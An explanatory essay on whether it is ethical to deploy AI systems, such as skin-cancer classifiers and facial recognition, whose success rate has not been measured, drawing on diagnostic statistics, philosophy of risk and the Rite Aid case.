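# Testing an AI system before use, and the ethics of deploying one whose success rate is unknown

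## What does it mean to know how well an AI system works?

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before use means running it on cases to which the testers already know the answers, while nobody acts on its outputs, and counting how often it succeeds. In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins discusses a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, which labels photographs of moles as malignant or harmless. Robbins claims that using the classifier would be unethical if it seldom labeled moles correctly, but does not specify how low a success rate that means. Robbins considers it equally unethical to use the classifier outside a testing environment if nobody knows how often it is correct.

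The two claims take up two sentences of a paper that is mainly about the opacity of machine learning. Nobody can explain, in terms a person could follow, why an opaque algorithm labels one mole malignant and another harmless. Robbins thinks this matters a great deal when an algorithm refuses someone a loan, because the applicant deserves reasons. It matters less for moles, on this view, because an opaque cancer detector is no problem if it is more effective than dermatologists. A hospital that gives up on explanations has little to go on except a measured success rate, so it needs to understand what such a rate is and what it would take to know one.

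### A defined task and an envelope around it

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Counting successes requires a rule for telling success from failure, and that rule comes from the system's function, the stated task it exists to perform. Robbins imagines a humanoid robot whose task is to "wash dishes", an example taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That might mean scrubbing whatever is in the sink, or it might mean looking for dirty plates around the house, putting the clean ones away and warning someone when the soap runs low. Two testers who watched the same robot for a week could count correctly and still report quite different success rates, because they interpreted the task differently. Success is easier to judge when a system sorts skin moles, because a pathologist can examine tissue from the mole and settle whether the label was right.

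A precisely defined function can still be the wrong one. If the makers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had defined its function as not letting the opponent win, messing up the board would have counted as a success.

Robbins thinks people must know five things about a machine before they can judge whether it is acceptable: its function, its training data (the examples it learned from), its inputs, its possible outputs and its boundaries (the physical or virtual limits on the situations it can meet). Most of these are easy to state for the mole classifier. It learned from photographs of moles, accepts a photograph of a mole, and returns one of two labels. Boundaries are harder to state. A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home, which its owner can check for trouble, but a robot that guides blind people outdoors could meet almost anything.

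DERM, a skin-lesion classifier in use in England's National Health Service (NHS), is an example of a system used within set boundaries. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers its first three months at one hospital department in north-west England. The department did not use DERM for patients under 18 or for anyone with four or more lesions. It also excluded lesions that were ulcerated or larger than 2.3 cm, and those under hair, tattoos or scars or on the palms, soles or genitals. Any success rate from that department therefore applies only to the remaining lesions.

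Robbins calls such a set of limits an "envelope". In robotics, the word means the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi uses it for surroundings that people build so that a simple machine can succeed, such as the closed box that lets a dishwasher clean plates well. Robbins makes an envelope a requirement for acceptable use as well as for success. People may use a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, provided they know enough about the five properties to confine it to conditions where it does its job without harming anyone.

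The five properties supply a rubric for judging an enveloped machine, but Robbins concedes that such a machine "may be spectacularly bad at achieving its function". Robbins works through the case of an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. The algorithm can be right or wrong both when it raises the alarm and when it stays silent. An ambulance service can use this to identify the possible mistakes, but it also needs to know how often each one happens to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

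### Counting two kinds of error

The mole classifier has the same four possible results. Suppose it examines 10,000 lesions, 2,000 of them malignant, and it detects 95% of the malignant ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Malignant lesions | Harmless lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled malignant | 1,900 (cancers found) | 800 (false alarms) | 2,700 |
| Labelled harmless | 100 (cancers missed) | 7,200 (correctly cleared) | 7,300 |
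| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Four terms describe these numbers:

- The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases the system sees: 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cancers that the system detects: 1,900 of 2,000, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it correctly clears: 7,200 of 8,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its "malignant" labels that are correct: 1,900 of 2,700, or about 70%.

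Someone with a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, needs the system to have high sensitivity, while someone the system has just labelled as having cancer needs to know its precision. In this example, that label is wrong three times in ten, even though sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the 70% figure holds only where about a fifth of lesions are malignant.

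Advertisements and headlines tend to favour accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct. The classifier in the table labels 9,100 of 10,000 lesions correctly, so its accuracy is 91%. A program that ignored the photograph and labelled every lesion harmless would be right about all 8,000 harmless lesions, giving it an accuracy of 80%, but it would never find a cancer. One way to address this problem is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The classifier scores 92.5% on this measure, and the program that labels every lesion harmless scores 50%. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a review of melanoma studies, reports balanced accuracy alongside plain accuracy.

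Accuracy can also understate how useful a system is. DermaSensor is a device that US regulators have authorised for family doctors. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, the device's main trial found a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity between 20.7% and 32.5%. At the lower specificity, a device with those rates would find 1,910 of the 2,000 cancers in the table and raise more than 6,300 false alarms. Its accuracy would be about 36%, less than half that of the program that calls everything harmless, yet few doctors would prefer the program. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless referral the same weight, but hardly anyone affected by the results does.

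Makers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Earnshaw and colleagues write that DERM might label a lesion as melanoma at an estimated probability of only 5%, because its designers prefer false alarms to missed cancers. They add that each hospital group can adjust this balance. A sensitivity figure therefore applies to a particular setting of the system as well as to a particular set of patients.

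The choice of patients can greatly change a measured success rate. Earnshaw and colleagues found that DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, a precision of 46.5% and a specificity of only 21%. They could calculate these rates only for the 353 lesions that had a laboratory diagnosis. Doctors do not usually cut out a lesion that looks harmless to them, so this group excluded most of the easy cases, and the 21% is a poor guide to how DERM handles all referrals. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Skin Analytics' own monitoring data show DERM finding about 98% of skin cancers. Both sensitivity figures could be right, since they come from different groups of patients, and interpreting either one requires knowing which group it came from.

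### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has long distinguished between a treatment's efficacy and its effectiveness. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999), which takes the terms from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, defines efficacy as the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances. Effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of healthcare. According to Haynes, almost all clinical trials assess efficacy, and they typically select carefully diagnosed patients who have no other serious illness and are very likely to follow the treatment. Researchers usually establish efficacy first, because a drug that fails when a hospital controls every dose is unlikely to do better among people who forget to take it.

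An AI system's efficacy is how well it performs its function under test conditions. A tester might use sharp, well-lit photographs, each with a confirmed diagnosis. In the department that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, DERM could not analyse the image for 208 of the 1,230 lesions, about one in six. A test on hand-picked photographs would not have revealed this problem. The success rate also depends on whether the tester counts those lesions as failures or excludes them.

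Cochrane's definitions also concern good and harm. A classifier could label moles very well and still leave patients no better off, for instance if doctors ignored it. Radiologists use a ladder of evidence that separates accuracy from benefit. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose bottom rung is technical feasibility, followed by the accuracy of the software on its own. The higher rungs are its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and finally on costs to society. Of the 421 papers it added to an earlier review, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy, and only about 24% reached any of the higher rungs. So when a vendor quotes a success rate for medical AI, it most likely measures how often the labels are correct.

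### Four states of knowledge

In practice, a user can be in one of four states of knowledge about how well a system works: it has never been tested, it has been tested elsewhere, it has been tested under the intended conditions, or it is monitored in use. These states describe the evidence someone has about a system in a particular place, so two hospitals that buy the same software can be in different states. Robbins doesn't make these distinctions in the second claim, which presents ignorance as all or nothing.

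A system is strictly "never tested" if nobody has compared its outputs with the right answers. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a system from one whose maker tested it and kept the results private. Antonissen and colleagues looked for published evidence on 173 radiology AI products with European certification and found none for 34% of them in 2023, down from 64% of 100 products in 2020. European law requires makers to provide clinical evidence before certification, but that evidence is not public. The makers of the products without published evidence may well have known a success rate, but a hospital choosing between those products had no figure it could inspect. Robbins complains that consumers, policymakers, lawyers and academics all lack information about AI, and results that a manufacturer keeps private don't help any of them.

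Phone apps have an even weaker record. None of the 41 dermatology apps in a study summarised in *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the study described the evidence behind them as inadequate. More recently, researchers tested ten AI skin cancer apps, and none met the benchmarks for accuracy, according to Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026).

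"Tested elsewhere" describes a system whose success rate was measured on other cases, such as a public collection of images or patients in another country. The Spanish classifier Quantus Skin shows how far such a rate can be from the one a clinic needs. Civio's *Mole or cancer?* (2025) reports that the vendor ran its first study entirely online, got promising results, and did not publish the study in a journal. Madrid dermatologists and academics then ran a clinical study and found a sensitivity for melanoma of 69.1%. At that rate, the system would miss 618 of the 2,000 cancers in the table above, compared with 100 for the imagined classifier.

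External validation, which means testing a system on cases from places or times that played no part in building it, is stronger evidence than a developer's own test. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found that only 42% of 26 approved products for analysing tissue samples had a published external validation. Even an external test may not include patients like those at the hospital that buys the product, and a high overall success rate does not show how well the system works for people the test left out. Robbins notes that skin cancer algorithms were trained mostly on data from fair-skinned patients and perform poorly on darker skin. Anyone who knows this should test the system on darker-skinned patients before using it on them, or restrict it to the patients whom the training data covers.

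Testing under the intended conditions means using the same kinds of patients, cameras and staff as in actual use. This can be done in a silent trial, or "shadow mode", in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the NHS in which radiologists could not see the software's outputs and reviewers examined them afterwards. The trial fits Robbins's exception for testing environments, although it took place in a working hospital. A silent trial cannot show how doctors would respond to the outputs. *TRIAGE* explains that this requires a study in which clinicians see them.

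Studies that follow patients forward through a clinic test AI in conditions close to those of its intended use, but often don't match them fully. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found 11 such studies of melanoma diagnosis, nine of which included only lesions that were already suspicious, pigmented or of a mole-like type. Sensitivity for AI working alone ranged from 16.4% to 100%, with an average of 80.9%. With results this varied, a hospital could not responsibly expect that average for itself.

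In the "monitored in use" state, people act on the outputs and someone keeps checking them against what later turns out to be true. Mistakes are hardest to find among the cases the system clears. A patient whose lesion it labels malignant goes on to see a specialist, and any mistake soon emerges, but a patient whose lesion it labels benign may go home. In the department that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, a dermatologist reviewed every discharge DERM proposed, which is how the hospital found four cancers among lesions DERM had judged benign. Most of the other patients in that group went home without a biopsy, so four is a minimum. The NHS rollout that Stanciuc describes, across 18 hospital trusts in south-east England from autumn 2026, allows discharge without a dermatologist seeing the patient. Without that check, counting missed cancers depends on following discharged patients until any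 cancer shows itself. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine practice, so how well they do this kind of work is largely unknown.

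## Why would it be wrong to use a system whose success rate is unknown?

Few people would defend using a mole classifier that seldom works. It is harder to see why using an untested one would be just as bad, since it might turn out to be excellent. In the 2019 paper, Robbins says little to support the claim that the two are equally bad, beyond remarking that how well a machine works clearly affects whether it is morally acceptable. Someone could agree with that and still think a hospital may use an untested classifier. A fuller argument has to draw on later work and on older writing about belief, negligence and risk.

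### Weighing benefits against harms

In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) considers governments that use machine learning for mass surveillance. Such surveillance does harm even when it works, because it intrudes on the privacy of everyone it covers. A government can justify that harm only by pointing to a benefit, such as catching terrorists, so Robbins treats effectiveness as necessary, though not sufficient, for justification. If facial recognition cameras keep raising false alarms and missing the people they are supposed to find, critics can object to them on that ground alone, without mentioning privacy.

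That argument is about systems that fail, so extending it to untested systems takes one more step. Weighing benefits against harms requires some idea of the size of each, and both depend on how often the system is right. Suppose the police scan 7.5 million people, 100 of them terrorists, which is roughly the same proportion as in Robbins's estimate of 100,000 terrorists worldwide. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would find 99 of the terrorists and flag about 75,000 innocent people. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would flag about 750. That difference could determine whether the scan is tolerable, and nobody could tell the detector's specificity just by looking at it.

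If an untested system is effective, there is a good reason to use it, but nobody can give that reason yet. A person whom the police stop because of a camera deserves an answer at the time. "It might work" is not good enough, because it would justify almost anything.

The same demand applies to whatever the system would replace. A hospital that has never measured how often its own dermatologists are right cannot show that keeping them is the better choice. Existing practice usually has a long record that would have revealed gross failures, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate. The argument from justification is therefore a reason to measure both, and not automatically a reason to keep existing practice.

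### Could an explanation replace a success rate?

Someone who doesn't know a system's success rate might try to justify using it by explaining how it works, as an engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine cannot rely on such explanations. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out London's argument in order to answer it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain even now why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors were entitled to use these drugs because they had evidence that patients improved.

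Explanations have a less reliable record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to a patient, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. London argues that medicine has to rely on testing where engineering can rely on explanation, because doctors understand so little about causes. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning puts patients at risk.

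Members of the public seem to share some of this view. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, which reports on two citizens' juries, found that jurors favoured accuracy over explanation more strongly in healthcare than in other settings. The paper also notes a weakness in that comparison. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice used or studied such systems, so jurors heard from no one affected by those decisions.

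If accuracy is what justifies using an opaque system, then using one whose accuracy is unknown is unjustified. London's argument therefore supports Robbins's claim about ignorance, although London was arguing against the demand for explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that the health benefit of an accurate system depends on what doctors do with its output. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, and are more likely to do so if they are experts in the field, have seen it make even a minor mistake, or find it opaque. Suppose an opaque program detects 95 of 100 cancers but doctors act on only four in five of its warnings, so 76 patients are treated. A simpler program that detects 85 would do better if doctors always acted on it.

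This is a good reply to anyone who relies on accuracy alone, but it doesn't help someone with an untested system, because it requires the hospital to know how patients fare when real doctors use the program, as well as how often the labels are correct. Two other critiques of London also add requirements, but a hospital could meet both without knowing whether its program works. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs and points out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to control how the machines can fail. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources.

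Explanations can, however, reveal mistakes in a system despite its good success rate. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Somebody who could see how the model treated asthma would notice the problem, as would somebody who tested the model on the decision doctors planned to make with it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that doctors and patients need explanations most while a system is in development or new, which is also when they have the least evidence about its success rate.

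### Clifford's shipowner

If a hospital uses an untested classifier that turns out to work very well, the patients benefit. The argument from justification leaves it unclear whether the hospital did anything wrong, since a justification existed all along. A much older argument addresses this case.

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagines a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old, was not well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many storms it has survived and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely,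 on this voyage and on many others. The owner's guilt is diminished "not one jot", since he took the same gamble with the passengers' lives and was lucky that the ship survived.

Clifford is best known for concluding that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Few people could live by that rule, and a hospital manager could obey it while still doing what Robbins condemns, by admitting to having no idea whether the classifier works and switching it on anyway. But Clifford also accepts, in the same essay, that even an owner who is certain his ship is safe has a duty to have her examined before trusting people's lives to her. That duty concerns what the owner does, so it also applies to a manager who has no belief about whether the classifier works.

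The owner's neglect is plain because he had reason to doubt the ship, many lives depended on her, and he could have paid for an inspection. It would be harder to condemn the owner of a new ship from a reputable yard, or one who was evacuating a burning port. Buyers of AI usually have reason for doubt too. The results that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues collected varied so widely that a buyer who knows only that a product is a melanoma classifier knows very little about how well it works.

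Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why it is a poor defence for a vendor to say that nobody has proved the product dangerous. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, which keeps unreliable findings out of textbooks. But for someone deciding whether to expose people to a possible danger, it would be irrational, and arguably immoral, to ignore early signs of it until they amounted to full scientific proof.

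Clifford's verdict on the lucky owner is more controversial. Most people blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, a puzzle philosophers call moral luck. If results affect blame, the owner whose ship arrives is less guilty than the one whose ship sinks. But he still had no right to take that chance with other people's lives, and Robbins's claim about ignorance depends only on that.

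Clifford also limits his argument by conceding that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to believe, because they get that evidence by acting and observing the results. This justification depends on somebody observing the results, so a hospital that never follows up the patients its classifier clears could not use it.

### Imposing a risk that nobody has measured

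The shipowner risks the passengers' lives without their knowledge. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that other considerations can override. The most obvious candidates are that the person agreed to the risk or that it brings a benefit that makes it worth bearing.

It is difficult to consent to a risk when nobody knows how large it is. A surgeon can tell a patient that one operation in fifty leads to a serious complication, and the patient can decide whether to go ahead. A doctor using an untested classifier can only say that nobody knows how often it is right. Some patients might still agree, as people do with experimental treatments, so consent is possible if the doctor admits that the success rate is unknown. A doctor who doesn't admit this deprives patients of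 that choice. Pedestrians usually have no choice about whether a facial recognition camera scans them.

An unmeasured risk is also hard to contest. Someone whom a camera wrongly identifies as a wanted criminal could challenge the match by showing how often the camera makes mistakes, but only if somebody has counted them. Many victims never learn that they are victims. Hansson illustrates this with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five in every thousand people exposed to it:

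- The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim.
- The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which patients would have been ill anyway.
- The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. Among a thousand people, that increase is indistinguishable from chance.

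The number of people harmed is the same each time. Hansson gives a rule of thumb that studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing rate.

Errors by a mole classifier resemble the harms from the second and third chemicals, because dermatologists miss some melanomas too. If dermatologists miss 5 in 100 melanomas and the classifier misses 10, a patient whose melanoma was missed by the classifier cannot know whether a dermatologist would have found it. In a small clinic, nobody may notice that the number of missed melanomas has doubled. Often, the people who suffer such harm can see it only if someone deliberately measures it.

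The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if they come to no harm and never find out. If he is right, using a classifier whose success rate is unknown could wrong even the patients it labels correctly. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss new work, Oberdiek compares risk to traps laid where someone might walk, which leave even a walker who misses them all with fewer safe paths to choose from. The reviewer finds this account of lost autonomy inadequate, and it is hard to name an option that a correctly diagnosed patient has lost. The case for testing doesn't depend on Oberdiek's account, because a classifier that labels 10,000 moles will almost certainly get some of them wrong, even though each patient faces only a risk of error.

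A more serious difficulty is that a right against risk seems to forbid ordinary activities. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the examples of driving to work, when the brakes might fail, and using an electrical appliance, which might start a fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. A risk might violate someone's rights only above a certain threshold, or people might be allowed to infringe the right if they compensate those affected. The paper finds practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

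If that is correct, a right against risk cannot establish Robbins's claim on its own. But both proposed solutions require measuring the risk. Without testing a classifier, nobody can show that its risk falls below a threshold, wherever that is set, or fairly compensate people for its uncounted errors. Endörfer asks what society owes to people who suffer severe harm from risky but highly beneficial activities. Driving belongs in that category because people know roughly what it achieves and how many people it kills. The maker of an untested system has not yet shown that the system belongs there too.

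### The objection from expected value

Decision theory provides the strongest objection to these arguments. Hansson explains that professional risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by how bad it would be. On the Bayesian view of rationality, people should assign a probability to every statement, including those about an untested system's success rate. They can then average over the possible rates and act on the result. On this view, an unknown rate is just another uncertain quantity, and acting under uncertainty is not especially wrong, since everyone does it all the time.

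Suppose tests have shown that system A is right 90% of the time. Nobody has tested system B, but a hospital thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 99% or 81%, an average of 90%. Each patient therefore faces a one-in-ten chance of an error with either system, and has no reason to prefer A. If no patient has a reason to prefer A, it is hard to see why the hospital should.

Over 10,000 uses, A will make about 1,000 errors, and chance will rarely move the total by more than about 60 in either direction. B will make either about 100 errors or about 1,900. Its expected total is also 1,000, but its actual total will never be close to that, because the same unknown rate applies to every use. Luck in one use of A tends to cancel out luck in another, but if B's error rate is high for the first patient, it is high for all of them.

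A hospital that cares only about the average number of errors could be indifferent between A and B, but it should still want to test B. Suppose its present practice makes 800 errors in 10,000 cases. Using B untested would average 1,000 errors, so without a test the hospital should keep its present practice. If it tests B first and uses it only if it proves to be the good version, it has an even chance of 100 errors or 800, which averages 450. Testing therefore prevents an average of 350 errors compared with the best option without a test. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Testing A again would prevent no errors, because the hospital already knows what the result would be.

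Testing B would also be quick in this example. In 100 cases with known answers, the good version would make about 1 error and the bad version about 19, so the hospital would rarely mistake one for the other.

The value of testing depends on how good present practice is:

| Errors under present practice | Average if the hospital uses B untested | Average if it tests B first and uses it only if it is better |
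|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 650 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, using B untested is better than doing nothing, and testing it first is better still. But patients get the worse of the two services while they wait for the test. On these numbers, testing is worth the delay unless the delay spans more than about 64% of the cases B would ever handle. In the bottom row, present practice is so poor that even the bad version of B would improve on it, so testing cannot change the decision and there is no reason to wait for it.

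Robbins discusses Elon Musk's complaint that opponents of self-driving cars are "killing people". The complaint has force because people may die while a system that would have saved them is delayed. Robbins replies that confining AI to suitable conditions leaves plenty of room for innovation, but that doesn't help people whom an excluded machine would have saved. Robbins concedes that a robot that triages hospital patients might do less harm than human staff, but thinks it nearly impossible to verify this before anyone uses the robot. The table suggests a better reply to Musk: rushing to use an untested system saves lives on average only if the alternative is bad enough, and testing it first usually saves more.

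Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, apply something like the expected-value argument to a real program. Google researchers had reported that it detected 92.4% of breast cancer tumours in images of lymph nodes, compared with 73.2% for a human. Anderson and Anderson point out that the human figure came from a single pathologist reviewing one set of slides, and that the program had not been fully validated. They still advise using it, because 92.4% is hard to match for people, who get tired and lose concentration.

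Their advice is reasonable if the program only suggests places for a pathologist to look, but it is a weaker argument for skipping further tests. They recommend treating developers' results as an upper bound, so a hospital should expect a result below 92.4%, and its own pathologists may find far more than 73.2%. The hospital could find out by running the program on old slides with known diagnoses. Hansson argues that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the risk, which is another reason to run this test.

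It is also unclear where the even odds on B came from. If present practice makes 800 errors, B is the better bet only if the chance of having the good version is above about 61%. Without any evidence, an enthusiastic manager might put that chance at 70% and buy B, while a cautious one might put it at 50% and decline. Hansson says that people rarely know exact probabilities outside textbook cases with dice and coins, and lack the mental capacity to reason with a probability for everything. A cruder attitude, such as "this may well fail", can serve them better.

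A Bayesian can fairly answer that turning B down is also a bet, namely that its chance of being good is below 61%. The hospital has to choose even if it refuses to name a number. But the less it trusts its own estimate of that chance, the more it should want a test that provides evidence.

### Where an unknown rate matters less

As the bottom row of the table illustrates, an unknown success rate matters only if some plausible value of it would change what people ought to do. This explains several exceptions to Robbins's claim, some of which Robbins accepts.

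Using a system whose success rate is unknown is easiest to justify when its outputs cannot hurt anyone. Robbins observes that even if AlphaGo took in live video from security cameras all over the world, it would still produce only legal moves in a board game. People can play against it without knowing how often it wins. An app that advises its user whether to wear a jacket is nearly as safe.

People need more evidence when they have more to lose. Hansson imagines someone who carefully checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. The check justifies saying "I know it is unloaded", but that person could quite reasonably object if somebody then pointed the gun at their head and asked to pull the trigger, even though the evidence is the same.

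People can also compensate for a machine's unknown success rate by limiting the damage it can do. Robbins would accept a robot with swinging hammers and rotating blades inside a protected arena, even if nobody knew how it selected its targets. The algorithm that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest seems a more useful example. Its worst error is missing a real cardiac arrest, which Robbins says leaves the caller no worse off than without the machine.

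An algorithm that misses a cardiac arrest does no harm only if the operator ignores its silence. Anderson and Anderson describe automation bias, the complacency that can set in once a machine takes over part of a professional's job. An operator who has learned to trust the algorithm may take its silence as reassurance and stop asking questions that would have revealed the cardiac arrest. The caller would then be worse off than with no algorithm. False alarms can also do harm, by sending an ambulance to one caller while another waits. A claim that the worst case is harmless may therefore need testing too.

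A human supervisor is a poor substitute for a known success rate. Robbins asks on what basis a supervisor could overrule an algorithm that labels someone a terrorist. The algorithm has drawn on far more data than the supervisor has seen, so it is easiest to confirm the label. A measured success rate would give the supervisor that basis. In the earlier example of 7.5 million people, with a specificity of 99%, only about one flagged person in 760 was a terrorist. A supervisor who knew that would have a strong reason to doubt each label.

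Nobody thinks a hospital does wrong by hiring a new dermatologist, though it does not know how often that person will be right. The argument allows this because the hospital has evidence of the dermatologist's ability. Examiners have tested the dermatologist, senior doctors have supervised years of training, and thousands of others with the same training have shown roughly what to expect. Robbins's objection would apply if the hospital let an unqualified stranger diagnose cancer.

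Scale also matters. Suppose 100 new doctors handle 100 cases each, and each doctor is equally likely, independently of the others, to have a success rate of 99% or 81%. Good and bad doctors would largely balance out, usually leaving between about 800 and 1,200 errors in the 10,000 cases. System B is also equally likely to have either success rate, but it would make about 100 errors or about 1,900, because the same system handles every case. The contrast is not absolute, since people with the same training can share a mistake, as the surgeons who preferred radical mastectomies did.

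### Equally wrong, or wrong by degrees?

Robbins's word "equally" is defensible as a claim about what is permissible. If using a system is justified only when it is effective, a hospital that knows its classifier is poor cannot justify using it, and neither can a hospital that has never tested its own, so both should stop.

A hospital that uses an untested system is usually less to blame than one that knowingly uses a bad system. The law generally treats people who knowingly cause harm more severely than people who cause it through carelessness, and here the expected harm is also smaller. If present practice makes 800 errors, a hospital that knowingly uses the bad version of B accepts 1,100 additional errors. A hospital that uses B untested can expect 200 additional errors on average, and has an even chance of preventing 700. It still acts wrongly, because it could have found out whether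 B was good.

The exception is someone who avoids testing because the result might be unwelcome. Clifford's shipowner suppressed his doubts because acting on them would have cost him money. A company that refuses to test its product so that it can keep saying it knows of no problem does much the same. It may even leave people worse off than a company that publishes a poor success rate, since people who know the rate can refuse to rely on the product.

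Some users know more than others about a system's success rate, and some have a better excuse for not knowing more. A clinic with no dermatologist within reach might defend using a classifier that researchers have tested only in another country. A large hospital has almost no excuse if it has thousands of old photographs with confirmed diagnoses and has never run its classifier on them.

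## What happened when organisations used systems they had not tested?

Two American cases suggest that an organisation using an untested system may not quickly notice if it works badly. A pharmacy chain used facial recognition for years, allegedly without ever learning how often it was right. The state of Michigan accused people of fraud for nearly two years using software whose findings were mostly wrong.

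### Rite Aid's watchlist

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its US stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people from security footage, phone photographs and other images, many of them blurry or badly lit. The software compared customers' faces with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones, usually without the score. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

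The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it and did not ask its first vendor whether anyone else had. In the contract, the vendor declined to promise anything about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications. A buyer who signs such a disclaimer can hardly claim to be relying on the vendor's word, though the disclaimer doesn't prove that the software is bad. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how many alerts were false. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no test results.

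Most of the evidence of false matches comes from December 2019 to July 2020, when employees recorded thousands of them. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. An entry added in the Bronx in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period. Over 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of this entry's alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

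The system was clearly wrong often, but nobody can say what share of its alerts were wrong. Company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they skipped about two-thirds. If a store had 900 alerts, and its staff recorded outcomes for 300 and marked 200 of those as bad, the true number of bad alerts could be anywhere from 200 to 800, and the system's precision could be between 11% and 78%. Its sensitivity would be even harder to work out, because the software produces no alert when it misses somebody on the watchlist.

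Acting on false alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them out before they could buy medicine, and accused them of theft in front of their families and co-workers. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work. They also called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

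A glance at the two pictures should have prevented that mistake. But the FTC alleges that Rite Aid taught its staff little or nothing about false matches, and that they often did more than an alert told them to. When told to observe someone or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, partly blames automation bias, the same tendency that might lead an emergency operator to trust an algorithm when it raises no alarm.

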